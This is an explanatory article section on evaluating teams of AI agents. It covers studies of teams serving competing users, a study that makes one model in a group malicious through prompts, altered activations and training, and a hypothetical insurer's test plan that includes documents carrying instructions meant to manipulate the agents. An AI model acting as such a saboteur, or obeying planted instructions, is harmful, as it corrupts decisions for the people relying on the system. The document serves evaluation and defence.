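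These tests use the single agent only as a reference point. A program can catch every sepsis case by treating everyone, but that is very expensive, so someone has to decide how much expense is acceptable. The results show that a team of agents may make that decision very differently from the single agent that a developer tested.

### Agents working for different people

Agents can also get in each other's way when each acts for a different user. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of this kind with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where the users cannot all get what they want. These are results for three of the settings, as percentages of the best possible outcome:

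| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

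The causes differed. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later appointment or other advice when they should have moved a routine visit.

The assistants had a simpler problem. They often placed the order before reading the special request. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but it was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule in the harness that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns with no changes.

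Adding a few rules to the instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, fixed most of the clinic's failures and raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is above the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator did not have the new rules. Since such simple changes had such large effects, these results are better evidence about particular set-ups than about any fixed limit on what teams can do.

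A team divided by role works for one user, so these findings apply to it less directly. They become relevant when a company runs many such teams and the teams compete for the same staff or budget. Agents that run on the same model may then all make the same choice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports this effect in a traffic experiment, where a shared warning led the main group of agents to keep avoiding a road even though this left the group worse off. Each agent's choice may have looked sensible on its own, so a tester can see the effect only by running many agents together.

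### One malicious member

A team's performance also depends on its least trustworthy model. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a group of five small Qwen2.5 models. They made it malicious in four ways: prompting it, altering its internal activity as it ran, training it on bad answers, and rewarding it for bad behaviour. On average, the group's scores fell by 7.12% on reasoning tests and 7.94% on safety tests.

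The harm done by a malicious model depended heavily on how the models collaborated. Routers were affected most, because no other model checks the answer when a question goes to the malicious one. On a test of whether models decline requests they should not fulfil, one router's score fell from 61.3% to as little as 16.8%. Averaged over all the tests, debate lost at most 4.79%.

This helps to explain why *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that a saboteur did little harm. The saboteur was an ordinary model with hostile instructions, and it had to persuade the other agents in a discussion. Yang and colleagues also found that prompting a model usually did less damage than altering or retraining it. Neither result should reassure a developer whose system lets a single agent issue a payment or delete a file without anyone else's approval.

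An outside supervisor that scored the models' first answers and excluded the worst ones restored performance to about 95% of its original level on average. It worked less well where safety was at stake. The router that had fallen to 16.8% recovered to about 49%, well short of 61.3%.

### What outlasts a ranking

Newer models have superseded all those that Ye and colleagues ranked in May 2025, and will soon supersede those in any ranking published now. Some models are retired before a study is finished. Kim and colleagues could not run Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the last two of their six benchmarks because Anthropic retired it in February 2026.

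Their check on newer models gives some idea of which findings last. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web browsing and looked for five patterns from the original study in each model. The patterns appeared in 11 of the 15 checks. For example, the best design for each model was either centralized or decentralized.

The equation's exact predictions did worse. It picked the hybrid design for all three models, but that design was never the best. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 39% and a single agent scored 45%, so a developer who trusted the equation would have paid for a team and got worse results.

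The benefit of a team also varied between models with the same score on a general index of ability. The best team improved on the single agent by 6.7% for GPT-5.2 and by about 40% for the two Gemini models. So a developer needs to recheck even general findings about teams with the model they plan to use.

Test methods last longer than rankings. A private set of tasks with reliable answers can serve for several generations of models, until the models solve nearly all of it or the questions leak. Knowledge of the work also lasts, such as which parts can proceed in parallel and which mistakes are serious. The case for using a team may not last, because if a new model lifts a single agent from 35% to 60% on a task, the other agents have less to add. The sepsis results are a reason not to assume that newer models will also make teams safer, since the most capable model had the largest gap.

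### A claims-handling team

Suppose an insurer receives 50,000 water-damage claims a year, and a single agent prepares each decision for a human handler. The firm is considering a team of four agents instead: a reader that extracts facts from the documents, an assessor that compares them with the policy, a critic that checks the assessment, and a writer that drafts the letter. All the numbers here are invented.

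The firm starts with published rankings. It rules out models that its data-protection rules don't allow or that cost too much, then compares the rest by their scores on functions similar to its four roles. Since many of the leaders are effectively tied, it keeps five models, including a cheap one and the model it already uses. Rankings are good enough for this step, because including a poor candidate wastes only a few test runs.

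Five models in four roles could form 625 teams. The firm begins with its current model in every role and changes the model in one role at a time, which gives 17 teams to test.

Next, the firm collects 900 closed claims. Two experienced handlers decide each one again, because some of the original decisions may have been wrong. The firm uses 200 claims to develop prompts, 400 to compare teams, and the 300 most recent for a final check. It keeps claims from the same storm in the same set. Before seeing any results, the firm writes down what would persuade it to deploy a team, including a limit on how many valid claims the team may refuse.

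All the candidates process the same 400 claims in the firm's own software. The firm also budgets as much for its current agent as a full team would cost, which is enough for two attempts at each claim and a final check.

| Configuration | Correct decisions | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Present agent | 84.0% | $0.30 |
| Present agent with the larger budget | 86.5% | $0.90 |
| Team with the present model in every role | 87.0% | $0.90 |
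| Best team, with a cheaper model as reader | 88.5% | $0.55 |

The best team is right on 42 claims that the present agent gets wrong but makes 24 errors that the agent doesn't, which gives it a lead of 4.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 8.5). It leads the agent with the larger budget by only 2.0 points (95% interval −1.9 to 5.9). The firm therefore has some evidence that the team would improve on its present system, but none that the team is more accurate than a single agent with a larger budget. The team's lower cost is a better reason to choose it.

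This team was also the best of 17, so luck probably inflated its score. On the 300 unused claims, the team gets 87.0% right and the current agent gets 83.0%. If exactly one of them is right on 48 of these claims, the interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points. Because that interval includes zero, the result is encouraging but not decisive. The firm could test more claims, or let the team prepare a small share of live claims while handlers continue to approve every decision.

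Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose the team never refuses urgent repairs to a vulnerable customer in the 300 claims. If a harm occurs at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/n. For 300 claims the limit is 1%, so the team could still make this mistake up to 500 times a year.

The firm therefore writes cases that are likely to cause trouble. In some, the reader passes on a wrong date, or a document contains instructions meant to manipulate the agents. In others, a target for closing claims quickly conflicts with the duty to pay valid ones. The firm also runs 200 claims from one flood at once, with only ten inspectors available. It repeats each case many times and compares the team with the single agent. One agent is responsible for the final outcome and has the authority to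 stop a claim. Some cases test whether it does so when another agent has made a mistake.

After launch, the firm stores every message with the version of the model that wrote it. Qi and colleagues explain that a small error can pass through several agents and become hard to trace, so a record of final decisions alone would do little to locate its source. Each month, handlers decide 200 randomly chosen claims before they see the team's answer. At an error rate of about 13%, the monthly estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a rise to 16% could easily go unnoticed for a while. Changes in cost, the number of unreadable replies or the critic's rejection rate may give an earlier warning.

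When a provider releases a new version of a model, the firm keeps the old one running and tests both on the 400 claims and a batch of recent ones. It tests the whole team even if only the reader has changed, because the assessor relies on the reader's output. It also repeats the safety cases. It gradually replaces the old claims, since each round of tuning makes them a less independent test. Every retest includes a single agent running on the newest model. If that agent does as well as the team for less money, the firm can retire the team.
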